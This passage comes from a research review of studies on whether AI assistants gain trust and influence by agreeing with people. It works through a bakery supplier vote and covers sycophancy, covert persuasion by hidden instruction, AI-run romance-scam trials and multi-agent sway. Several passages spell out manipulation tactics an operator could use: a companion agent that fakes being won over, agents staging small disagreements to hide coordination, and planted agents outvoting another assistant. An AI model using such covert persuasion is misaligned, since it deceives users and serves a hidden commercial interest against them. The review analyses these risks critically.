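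A simplified version of their account works like this. Suppose Priya would rate Halden at 30 out of 100, Daniel would rate it at 70, and the assistant's information points to 50. The assistant shades its answer by 10 points towards whoever is asking, so it tells Priya 40 and Daniel 60. If both of them expect this, Priya adds 10, Daniel subtracts 10, and both arrive at 50. In symbols, the user hears

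m = s + b

where s is the honest assessment and b is the slant towards the user's view (negative for Priya, positive for Daniel). The user subtracts the slant they expect, e, and is left with

s + (b − e)

Only the unexpected part of the slant has any effect. If the assistant shades its answers by 25 points and Priya and Daniel expect 10, the other 15 points sway them, and Priya ends up at 35 and Daniel at 65.

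Two findings fit this account. People converged less with help from the version that was more sycophantic than they were used to. And people who used AI tools at least weekly, who should know best how chatbots behave, converged more than those who used them less. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as taking a chatbot's arguments more seriously, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

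If the account is right, an assistant gains very little by agreeing when people expect it to, as the credibility calculation also implies for a speaker who always agrees. But an assistant known for flattery could be quite convincing on the rare occasions when it disagrees. Suppose Daniel rates Halden at 70 and the assistant says 40. He assumes it has shifted even that figure toward his own, so he concludes that its honest answer is 30. This would only work if Daniel thought flattery was the assistant's only bias. If he knew about a commission, he would have to correct for that bias too.

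### Facts and rapport

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, compared eight ways of instructing a chatbot to change people's political attitudes. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It shifted attitudes by 2.26 percentage points more than a plain instruction to persuade.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which parts of a persuasive conversation were needed to change people's minds. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, with an average of 82. A model then argued against the theory, and participants rated their confidence again. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points.

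Other participants got versions that lacked some part of the standard one. The researchers also had a model score how much the AI's first message relied on rapport (validation, shared values, attention to feelings) and on factual rebuttal. The table shows how many standard deviations each version's scores were above or below those of the standard version.

| What the researchers told the AI to do | Rapport | Factual rebuttal | Fall in belief (points) |
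|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade, using evidence (standard version) | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Inform, without trying to persuade | −1.42 | −0.17 | 11.6 |
| Persuade, but as briefly as possible | −1.12 | −0.35 | 13.8 |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | −0.03 | −1.90 | 3.8 |

Two of the versions lost much of their rapport but worked about as well as the original. The version without evidence kept its rapport but lost about two-thirds of its effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

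This is good evidence that rapport isn't necessary for changing a belief, but weaker evidence that it contributes nothing. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so rapport might still add two or three points. Nobody tested adding rapport or spreading it over the days before the argument. The version without evidence also left out logical argument, so "facts" here includes reasoning.

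Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversations reduced belief more among people who already trusted AI. Each extra point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with a further fall in belief of about 2.1 points. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation raised trust by roughly half a point on similar scales. If trust gained through affirmation had the same effect as existing trust, it would add about one point to a fall in belief of ten or more. This estimate is crude, since the trust questions differed and people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons. Still, it suggests that the second link could be real but small.

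Another group heard beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not clearly different from the drop in the standard version. Disclosing the Halden commission might therefore make the assistant's compliments less persuasive without weakening a good price comparison much. However, these participants learned only that the AI wanted to persuade them, and nobody stood to profit from it.

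### Some evidence for rapport

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found less evidence that facts persuade people and more evidence that rapport does. In two experiments with 19,145 people, models argued about the minimum wage or about college fees for immigrants without legal status. The fact-heavy instruction from *The Levers of Political Persuasion* worked no better overall than a plain one. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

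They then had a model rate the conversations in the second experiment for ten strategies, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings for named sources and statistics had almost no relation to how much people's attitudes changed. But each extra point for rapport and affirmation went with 0.12 points more attitude change on a five-point scale. A conversation rated two points higher therefore went with about 0.24 points more change, which is about half of the models' average effects of 0.4 to 0.6 points.

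This is the most favourable result for the strategy among the studies of attitudes, but the cause and effect may be reversed. A model can easily validate somebody who is already being persuaded, and it has more to rebut when somebody resists. The ratings are consistent with this, since an argumentative style went with much less attitude change. Chen and colleagues warn that people's receptiveness may have shaped the strategies the models used. The conspiracy experiment assigned its versions at random, so it deserves more weight on whether rapport matters, though it could have missed a modest effect.

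The two studies' findings on facts conflict less than they seem to. Removing all the evidence from an argument makes it much less persuasive, but adding citations to an argument that already has some may not help. In the conspiracy experiment, the brief version contained about a third fewer factual claims than the standard one and was at least as persuasive.

### Getting people to act

An assistant can change Daniel's opinion of Halden without changing his vote, and sometimes the reverse. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effects on people's attitudes and on whether they signed were uncorrelated. How much people said they had learned from a conversation correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.87) but had no clear relation to whether they signed (−0.15).

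The second experiment compared eight ways of getting people to sign. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest gain of the eight. Letting the model choose how to combine all the other approaches produced the largest gain, 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points.

None of the eight strategies isolated the effect of rapport. The closest was "commitment escalation", which gained 20.6 points. The model began with values it shared with the person, drew out a stated intention, and then asked for a pledge, so that signing would seem consistent. This sequence moved from agreement to a request in about seven minutes, but it did no better than making a plan, which needs no agreement.

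The eight versions had similar effects on whether people signed, and even the fact-heavy one worked quite well. Strategy mattered much more for attitudes, which some versions barely changed. If the style of a conversation makes little difference to whether people sign, a friendlier style may not make much difference either. The researchers suspect that getting people to have the conversation at all is the harder problem, and a pleasant assistant may have an advantage there.

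The change in attitudes also came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from those who already had. This suggests a more modest use for agreement. If Daniel already leans towards Halden, the assistant only needs him to keep that view until Friday and act on it. The more sycophantic chatbot in the decision experiment did leave people's leanings unchanged. Agreeing with Priya about Halden, however, would probably make it harder to change her mind.

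Signing a petition takes only a name and an email address. Voting for a three-year contract is a bigger commitment, and Daniel's colleagues may ask him to explain his vote. A pleasant conversation might be enough to get the signature, just as people in Baron's experiment did favours for a stranger they liked, but it wouldn't give Daniel any reasons to offer Owen for his vote.

### A week of friendship, then a request

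*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the full sequence. It studied romance scams, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member trained in the scammers' methods. The other was a language model that made typing errors, waited before answering and sometimes wrote first.

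The AI and the human partner both followed a plan of friendly interest and emotional support. On the last day, each asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One volunteer described it as a very good listener who made them feel "heard and understood".

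This result fits the second link, since the more trusted partner also got more compliance. But the sample is very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out before the end. A standard test on the compliance counts gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both partners. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, and gave different reasons for installing them. Some people may just have preferred the productivity tool.

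A larger problem is that both partners built rapport. The study had no partner who was merely polite for a week, so it can't show how many people would have installed the app anyway. The AI was also much more attentive than the human, who was doing this as part of a job, so the difference may reflect time and attention more than agreement. And the volunteers thought they were making a friend, whereas the bakery's staff know they are talking to software.

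Real scammers make consequential requests after weeks of rapport, and victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. Their accounts suggest that rapport is only part of the method. Operators drop anyone who seems sceptical, answers rarely or has no money, so the people who reach the final stage have been selected, like the guests at a Unification Church workshop. Before making large demands, operators also show victims fake profits and often let them withdraw some real money. This tactic resembles the real help that Sobel's hostile adviser gives first more than it resembles flattery.

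The gangs evidently don't expect trust alone to lead to payment. At one site, 87% of the staff befriended victims, mostly from scripts. Senior specialists took over when it was time to ask for money, because that stage required improvising and responding carefully to the victim's doubts.

### Twelve weeks with the same assistant

The longest of these studies found the smallest effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. The assistant behaved normally for the first four weeks, and people's trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

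For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the assistant with a hidden instruction. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, this version argued in passing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. At the end, some participants who had used the normal assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy with a separate chatbot inside a survey.

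The eight weeks of covert persuasion, by an assistant these people used for three months, moved their opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation, with a chatbot they had no history with, moved it by 0.36, about ten times as far. If the policy had been on a ballot, those effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The familiar assistant had few chances to argue for the policy, so this result doesn't show that familiarity is useless. The subject came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. When the assistant raised the policy, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for the participants who never encountered the subject raises the estimated effect only to about 0.07 standard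 deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their views shifted no further.

A smaller test within the same study suggests that the main obstacle was a lack of discussion. In the third week, the researchers paid people to talk to the assistant about social media and told some versions of it to be more positive than others. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and over half of the effect remained three weeks later.

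Velez and colleagues also checked whether the covert arguments worked better on people who had trusted the assistant beforehand. The arguments moved those people by 0.060 standard deviations and everyone else by 0.021. We would expect a difference in this direction if the strategy works, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Even if it is real, it is about a ninth of the effect of one open conversation.

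People who used the covert version trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs, but they were a little more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. In Hollander's terms, this is a group member using up credit.

The bakery's assistant has a large advantage over this one because it doesn't have to wait for someone to mention suppliers. The chat exists to choose one, and everybody expects a recommendation before Friday. So a shortage of openings would not protect the bakery's members. Checking the assistant's case for Halden against the other three bids would protect them better.

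### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests weeks of agreement followed by one consequential request. The decision experiment varied agreement at random, but only for three minutes and with no later request. The scam study included a week of rapport and then a request, but had no comparison group without the rapport. Velez and colleagues gave people an assistant for months, but didn't vary how agreeable it was from person to person and made no request at the end.

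A proper test would give half the participants an agreeable assistant for several weeks and the other half an equally competent neutral one. Both assistants would then recommend the same option in the same words. The option should be slightly worse than an alternative, so that people wouldn't choose it on its merits, and choosing it should require them to give something up. Measuring trust just before the recommendation would show whether the agreeable assistant had earned any, and whether people who trusted it more were more likely to follow its advice.

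The test would need many participants. If half the people with the neutral assistant followed its advice, a test with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect a rise to 60%. Detecting a rise to 55% would take nearly 1,600 in each group, or about as many people in total as Velez and colleagues recruited.

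## What changes when a person talks with several AI agents, or several people share one?

When several AI agents share a conversation, one can build rapport with a person while another tries to persuade them. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested this arrangement on 480 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. It is one of the few experiments that randomly assign rapport and then measure opinion change, so it bears directly on the second link.

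### A companion that comes round

Participants first rated their own habits. Some then chatted for five turns with an agent called Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning, whichever they had rated lowest. The researchers had instructed Yuu to talk about itself, show empathy and ask questions. A second agent, the persuader, then joined and argued for regular or balanced meals for five turns. Yuu posed as a fellow listener, raising doubts for two turns and accepting the persuader's case in the third.

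Of the other three groups, one skipped the friendly chat, one had the chat but met a Yuu that never accepted the argument, and one talked only to the persuader. Each of the four groups had 120 people. The table compares the other groups' attitude change with that of the persuader-only group. The first two figures are calculated by subtraction from the differences that Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Version | Attitude change compared with the persuader alone (five-point scale) |
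|---|---|
| Friendly chat, Yuu accepts the argument | +0.27 (not significant) |
| No chat, Yuu accepts the argument | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Friendly chat, Yuu stays unpersuaded | −0.36 (significant) |

When Yuu accepted the argument, the friendly chat added 0.425 points of attitude change, a fairly large effect for five turns of small talk. But even the best version was not significantly more persuasive than the persuader alone. Adding a companion is also risky, because an unpersuaded one led to less attitude change than having no companion.

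Participants later reread their own messages and rated how much they had accepted the argument at each point. Acceptance jumped in the third turn, when Yuu went from doubting the argument to agreeing with it. But in the first two turns, people with a doubting Yuu had accepted the argument less than people with only the persuader, so part of the jump made up for the acceptance lost to Yuu's doubts.

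Yuu's doubts also echoed what a reluctant participant was probably thinking, so Yuu in effect agreed with people first and was persuaded later. No group had the friendly chat followed by the persuader alone, so the chat may have worked without Yuu's change of mind, for example by making people think about their bad habits for longer. But the group with the unpersuaded Yuu had the same chat and changed least of all. Perhaps people follow a companion they like, whether or not it is persuaded. Testing that would require a fifth group, with an unpersuaded Yuu and no chat.

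To measure attitude change, the researchers asked people beforehand how often they ate three meals a day or thought about balance, and afterwards how often they would like to. Most people want to eat better than they do, so this inflates the measured change in every group, though it doesn't explain the differences between groups. Participants had also practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, which may have drawn their attention to Yuu's conversion.

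An operator could copy this in the bakery. A second assistant could sympathise with Daniel about the night shifts, suggest that Halden may be too expensive, and then say that the price table has convinced it otherwise. Daniel might be less wary of that assistant because it doesn't seem to be selling anything.

### Supporters who switch sides

*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives the full results of an experiment with 127 people and three agents. Some participants saw two supportive agents turn against them one after the other, which is close to a test of agreeing first and opposing later.

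In the factual task, participants judged claims such as "Koalas belong to the bear family" on a scale from −50 to +50 and updated their answers after each of four rounds. The table shows how far the average participant had moved towards the opposing view, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Arrangement | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents oppose throughout | 10 | 16 |
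| One opposes, two support throughout | 13 | 14 |
| One opposes, the supporters switch in rounds three and four | 0 | 8 |

People moved about eight points once their supporters began to switch, compared with about one point over the same rounds when the supporters stayed loyal, as expected if the strategy works. But these two groups were already 13 points apart at the end of round two, before their treatment differed, so chance can evidently produce gaps of that size here. Lee and Lee found no reliable differences between the arrangements on this measure and no reliable change over time. People who faced three opponents from the start ended up about twice as far from their original view as people whose supporters switched.

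Regardless of direction, the switching group moved least, by an average of 18 points across the rounds, compared with 24 for the single-dissenter group and 31 for the group with three opponents. (In Lee and Lee's separately published summary, the single-dissenter group moved least, but the gap between it and the switching group was not significant.) On questions of value, which are also part of choosing a supplier, all three groups moved about 11 points.

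By the end of the factual task, people whose supporters had switched were 28 points more confident in their answers than at the start, on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 points for people whose supporters stayed loyal. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. But 11 points of the 14-point gap between the groups were already there after round two, before any agent had switched, so the gap seems to be weak evidence for the strategy.

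The effect on trust is clearer. On a seven-point scale, people rated their trust in the agents at about 3.5 when all three opposed them and about 4.7 when two supported them. They trusted the lone dissenter nearly as much as the two supporters. When the supporters switched sides, the rating was about 4.1, so switching seems to have removed about half of the trust gained through support. Agreement therefore did increase trust, but the more trusted groups of agents were no better at changing people's opinions.

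Participants interpreted the switch differently, which averages don't show. One wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Another publicly went along with a sudden shift without being convinced. Some dismissed their supporters as "yes-men", and those supporters had presumably earned little trust that could later help sway them.

To isolate the effect of agreeing first, the experiment would have needed a comparison with two agents that stayed neutral for two rounds and then opposed the participant with the same arguments. The support also lasted only minutes, and because a dissenter had been arguing all along, the supporters seemed to have been won over when they switched sides, much as Yuu was. That differs from a friend who agrees for two weeks and then asks for something. Participants also had nothing to lose if they were wrong about koalas.

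### More voices, more pressure

The number of agents matters too. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), about 90 people discussed driverless cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents agreed with each person on one topic and disagreed on the other. Every version used the same arguments, so only the number of agents differed.

When the agents disagreed with people, three agents moved people 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points further away. Five agents did not do significantly better than one. Song and colleagues suspect that people found five unanimous opponents pushy and held to their own views more firmly. That is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, too few to establish that five agents work less well than three.

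When the agents agreed, five of them strengthened people's existing views by 0.58 points, compared with 0.13 for three. A single agent strengthened views by 0.25, not significantly different from either. Agreement from several agents may therefore help keep Daniel on Halden's side if he is already there, but it would make Priya harder to persuade.

People facing more agents felt more pressure to agree, and one compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". But they did not report being more influenced by the information, which is roughly how a rational listener should respond to agents that share a model. In the earlier credibility calculation, one stranger's contradiction cut Priya's confidence from 70% to 50%. Contradictions from three independent strangers would cut it to about 16%. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one stranger,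 and her confidence should fall only to 50%.

People have more trouble counting the voices in a group correctly when they don't know which ones are AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three for short writing, ethics and survival-ranking tasks, without telling them that some of their teammates were AI agents. Participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI and mistook 28% of the humans for AI.

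The AI teammates were either supportive or contrarian. On a 7-point scale, participants rated their trust in supportive agents at 5.57, contrarian agents at 4.87, and human teammates at 5.47. Supportive agents therefore earned about as much trust as human teammates, and much of the gap between the two kinds of agent seems to come from people trusting agents less when the agents contradict them. These ratings are evidence only for the link between agreement and trust, since they don't show whether the supportive agents changed anyone's answers.

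### The share of members that are AI

Groups also develop shared ways of describing things, and an agent can influence those without arguing for anything. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, groups of 24 spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape. In each round, members wrote a description, then saw a randomly chosen partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied how many of the 24 were AI agents.

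With three agents, the group's final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group, and the agents tended to move towards the humans' language. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, agreement fell by 23% and 15% respectively. At three-quarters, the group agreed strongly again, but on the kind of description the agents preferred. These descriptions listed triangles and squares, where humans had preferred ones such as a sitting rabbit. When agents made up at least a third of the group, humans moved towards the agents' language more than the agents moved towards theirs.

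People in the group where three-quarters of the members were agents had adopted the agents' language, but they also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did.

One part of the study bears closely on the disagreement between Hollander and Moscovici. In groups where a third of the members were agents, the researchers told the agents either to adopt their partners' expressions or to stick to their own. They then measured the ratio of the agents' influence over the ideas in the final description to their influence over its wording. This ratio fell by 43% when the agents accommodated their partners and more than doubled when they persisted, but the groups with persistent agents agreed about 10% less in the end.

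The researchers conclude that agents gain most from adapting early and holding firm later, the order Hollander described. In the ordinary groups, both humans and agents copied more in the first 20 rounds and settled down in the last 20. But each instruction applied for the whole game, so the researchers didn't test an agent that accommodated its partners for 20 rounds and then stopped. They also appear to have tested each proportion of agents in only one group, and people care far less about naming a shape than about choosing a packaging supplier.

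A group of four employees and one assistant is 20% AI, which is between the share at which the agents mostly followed and the share at which they began to lead. If an operator gave each employee a personal assistant and let all four assistants post in the chat, half the group would be AI.

### One assistant with several users

Developers train most assistants to serve one person. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has a single slot for the user, so messages from Priya and Daniel would reach the model as one block of text with their names in it. Training also typically combines people's preferences into a single score for each reply, rather than a separate score for each person. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever writes more assertively or appears more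 often. If so, Daniel could get the assistant to side with him just by posting more than Ruth.

The study tested 26 models on cases where the right answer depended on rank, such as a chief executive ordering a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' requests conflicted. The models also leaked more private information as conversations went on. That is a risk for Priya if she has privately told the assistant the most the bakery could pay.

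The bakery's members have equal votes, so rank can't settle their disagreement. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studied conflicts of this kind by giving five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing personas to follow, with no rule about which took priority. The models could identify the conflict when asked directly, but often didn't mention it in their answers. They frequently favoured one side, and even answers that looked like compromises could do so. The conflicting instructions came in a single prompt, not from people arguing in a chat. If assistants behave the same way in groups, a summary that seems to balance Priya's and Daniel's views could favour Daniel's.

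Most evidence that models affirm both sides comes from separate conversations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same Reddit test in which GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties in a quarter of disputes. The test gives the model only one side at a time, as if Priya and Daniel had each messaged the assistant privately.

In a shared chat, the AI has both people's accounts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to that situation, with 60 disputes in which the model reads both parties' accounts of the same facts. The researchers labelled one party "me" and the other "them", then swapped the labels to see whether the verdict depended on the facts or on which party was the user. They also let two models consult a copy of themselves that was not told which party was the user. The models mostly accepted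 the copy's verdict, which reduced the bias towards the user.

That remedy works in a private chat because only one party to the dispute is a user, but in the bakery's chat Priya and Daniel both are. The assistant might side with whoever wrote last, asked it the question, or chairs the meeting, and its developer may never have considered which of them it would favor.

Few studies have looked directly at shared assistants. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, searched more than 4,000 records and found 58 studies in which an assistant designed for one person involved other people. Some of those people never used the assistant and were involved only because it overheard them or stored information about them. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes research on AI agents in group settings as small but growing, and reports finding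 no earlier study by a builder who had put a personalised agent into existing group chats.

Studies that put an assistant into a group chat may mainly measure whether people like having it there. In *GroupGPT* (2026), over 70% of users who tried the assistant found its contributions helpful, and 9% felt any discomfort. But an assistant that told everybody they were right might score just as well. No experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant that affirms each member in turn gains more influence over the group's decision.

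### What members learn by comparing answers

Contradictory endorsements are easier to spot in a shared chat than in private messages. Suppose each of the four members privately asks the assistant whether payment terms matter more than fast delivery, and it agrees with each member's view. If the members are split two against two, four of the six possible pairs would discover the contradiction by comparing answers. If they are split three against one, three of the six would. If two colleagues chosen at random compared answers to three separate questions, each with a two-two split, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one contradiction.

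This assumes that the assistant takes a clear side, which it may avoid doing. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* quotes a reply in which Google's Gemini told a user that he was not in the wrong, but added a "tiny" warning that this depended on how hard he had mocked the other person. Two people who each received a reply like that could compare them and find no direct contradiction.

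People also look for signs of coordination among several agents. Some of Lee and Lee's participants thought unanimous agents seemed scripted and asked why none had raised a counterpoint. Some also became suspicious when an agent switched sides without explanation. An operator could avoid both reactions by having the agents disagree on small matters and explain each change of mind, as Yuu did when it accepted the persuader's case.

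Comparing answers is better at exposing an assistant that agrees with people's conflicting opinions than one that only says it understands their concerns. If an assistant privately told Priya that it understood her worry about cash, and told Daniel that it understood his worry about late vans, it would gain some goodwill from each without contradicting itself. If it then recommended Halden to both, they would find that it had given them the same advice. They would have to look at the other three bids to learn whether that advice was good.

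## Do AI agents gain influence over one another by agreeing?

If each of the bakery's four employees had a personal AI assistant, the assistants could discuss the bids and settle on a supplier before anyone voted. An operator who wanted Halden to win would then have to influence the assistants as well as the employees. No experiment appears to have tested whether an agent can gain influence over other agents by agreeing with them first. AI agents give way to one another, often too easily, but the known causes are mostly how many agents take a side, how long their arguments are and how consistently they repeat themselves.

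### Compliant werewolves

*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agreeable agents do better in groups. The researchers used a 70-item questionnaire to score each model from 0 (compliant, or inclined to listen and accommodate) to 100 (persuasive).

The models then played Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who kill someone each night. The other six form the good team, which includes a seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and a witch, who has one antidote and one poison. Each day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The good team wins by removing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors.

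When the researchers assigned roles at random, the more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games and the more persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. Each model seems to have played 72 of these games, so the least successful compliant model would have won 39 and the most successful persuasive model 37.

The researchers also ran six fixed line-ups for 20 games each. Werewolves won 45% of games in two line-ups where compliant models played them, and 10% in two where persuasive models did. He and colleagues conclude that a compliant style helps honest models cooperate and dishonest ones hide.

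The table shows all six line-ups. The werewolves' identities are inferred by matching their average rate of correct role guesses to the rates for each developer's models.

| Line-up | Developers of the werewolf models | Werewolf wins in 20 games |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | OpenAI (both) | 2 |
| H1 | OpenAI (both) | 2 |
| L2 | Zhipu and ByteDance | 4 |
| H2 | Google and Alibaba | 5 |
| R2 | Zhipu and ByteDance | 9 |
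| L1 | Anthropic and DeepSeek | 9 |

For two line-ups chosen in advance, a gap as large as nine wins against two would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The spread across all six line-ups is also wider than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02), so it probably mattered which models played the werewolves.

It is much less clear that compliance was the reason. The most compliant pair, from Zhipu and ByteDance, won nine games in one line-up but only four in another, one fewer than a pair that included Google's Gemini 3.5, the second most persuasive model in the study. The werewolves in both 10% line-ups were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, and GPT-3.5 is years older than most of its opponents. In two of the published sample games, these models accuse other players with the same stock sentence, which none of the innocent players use, so an attentive opponent could have identified them from that alone.

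The questionnaire is a bigger problem. All the models scored between 86.0 and 94.6, so even the "compliant" ones were near the persuasive end. Most questions also ask which tactic works best on other people. One asks how to influence a decision-maker with a strong opposing view, and the first option is to agree with that view and then present your own. A model that tended to influence others by agreeing may therefore have scored as persuasive. A lower score could just reflect less knowledge of persuasion research.

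Winning and surviving don't amount to influence either. A villager who persuades nobody still wins if the seer finds the werewolves, and a player can survive because the others have barely noticed it. The compliant models also identified other players' roles more accurately, at 44% to 53% compared with 35% to 42%, which could explain their extra wins. A better measure of influence would be how often the other players' votes moved towards the person a player had accused, but He and colleagues do not report this.

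One sample game shows that a player can express trust in another without voting with them. A human werewolf pretended to be the seer and vouched for a player run by Gemini. Gemini's player said it would "definitely side with" the human and repeated its support the next day. But it voted for a different target from the one the human wanted on the first day and helped vote the human out on the second, though the werewolves still won the game.

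In another game, a werewolf run by DeepSeek backed its human partner's accusation. Claude's player called this "bandwagon agreement" suspicious, then voted with the two werewolves. These are single games, but they give good reason not to treat an agent's stated trust or suspicion as evidence of whether it was influenced.

### Consistency and ability

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured influence between models more directly. In its game, 24 agents chose among three meaningless five-letter labels. At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. In one version, eight agents ran on Claude Opus 5, eight on the smaller Sonnet 5 and eight on the still smaller Haiku 4.5, and each model's agents started with memories full of that model's own label. No label was better than the others, so the one the group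 settled on shows which model had the most influence.

In all seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When 12 agents of a larger model faced 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. When three similarly sized models from different families played, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, close to chance.

The stronger models didn't win by being more accommodating. Whichever label was most common in an agent's memory, a stronger model said it more often than its share of the memory would suggest, so hearing a few other labels changed its speech less. The researchers call this tendency assertion strength, w. They describe how the share x of label k changes over time as

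dx(k)/dτ = x(k) × [w(k) x(k) − A]

where w(k) is the assertion strength of the model that started with label k, and one unit of τ is roughly the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. A is the sum of w(j) x(j)² over all the labels j, which works out as the average of w(j) x(j) across everything the agents say. A label spreads if w(k) x(k) is above that average.

Three of Google's Gemma 4 models had estimated strengths of 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from the largest model to the smallest. From a three-way tie, the largest model's label would at first grow at 13% per unit of time and the middle one's at 5%, while the smallest one's would shrink at 18%. In practice the process is noisy, and the largest model's label won 78% of the time.

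This looks more like Moscovici's consistent dissenter than Hollander's conformist, who builds up idiosyncrasy credit before deviating. But the agents had no record of who had said which label, so none could have earned credit by agreeing. The game shows that an agent can gain influence without agreeing first, but not whether agreeing would have helped. It is also another reason to compare models of equal ability before attributing a Werewolf win to a compliant style.

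Ability does not create a fixed ranking of influence, though. According to *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, smaller models usually deferred to larger ones, but larger models deferred more often when the researchers rotated the answers. The system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model, could also change how the agents behaved, so the bakery's reseller could presumably make its own assistants more stubborn by telling them to be.

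### Numbers and length

Agents that exchange arguments are also affected by how many opponents they have. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent answered questions after reading the opinions of five others. The researchers secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer.

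Most models' accuracy held up against one or two such opponents but fell sharply once there were three, a majority of the five. When all five argued for the wrong answer, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Opponents running on more capable models lowered accuracy more than those running on weaker ones.

A single opponent was also more misleading when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. On questions about social stereotypes where the text gave enough information to answer, the longer argument lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about ten percentage points. Three opponents misled that model more on academic questions when they stressed their expertise or used formal logic. These styles had little extra effect on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, which the majority had already swayed without them.

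In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk one another out of correct answers. In one comparison, the persuading model succeeded 46% of the time with its argument alone, and 66% when it also sent the reasoning it had written before answering. Replacing that reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length still produced 62% success, more than four-fifths of the gain, though the researchers attribute the improvement to the reasoning's logic. Reasoning from a different model lowered success to 32%, so content does matter, at least when it doesn't match the argument.

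Weaker models were easier to persuade in this study too, but using a stronger model as the persuader made little difference. This conflicts with Ko and colleagues' finding about capable opponents, but their main comparison used three opponents at once, while Zhao and colleagues mostly tested one model against another.

Neither experiment included an opponent that agreed first. Ko and colleagues used a single round with no memory of earlier exchanges, so no agent could have built up trust. They list trust and cumulative influence among topics for future work. If their results carry over to the bakery, the reseller may not need rapport between agents. Suppose Owen's assistant asks five other agents which supplier they prefer, and the reseller runs three of them. The reseller could probably get the answer it wants by having all three recommend Halden at length.

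### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Developers often have several agents debate a question, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes, but this fails if the agents agree too readily. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. They tested two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on difficult academic questions (MMLU-Pro) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA).

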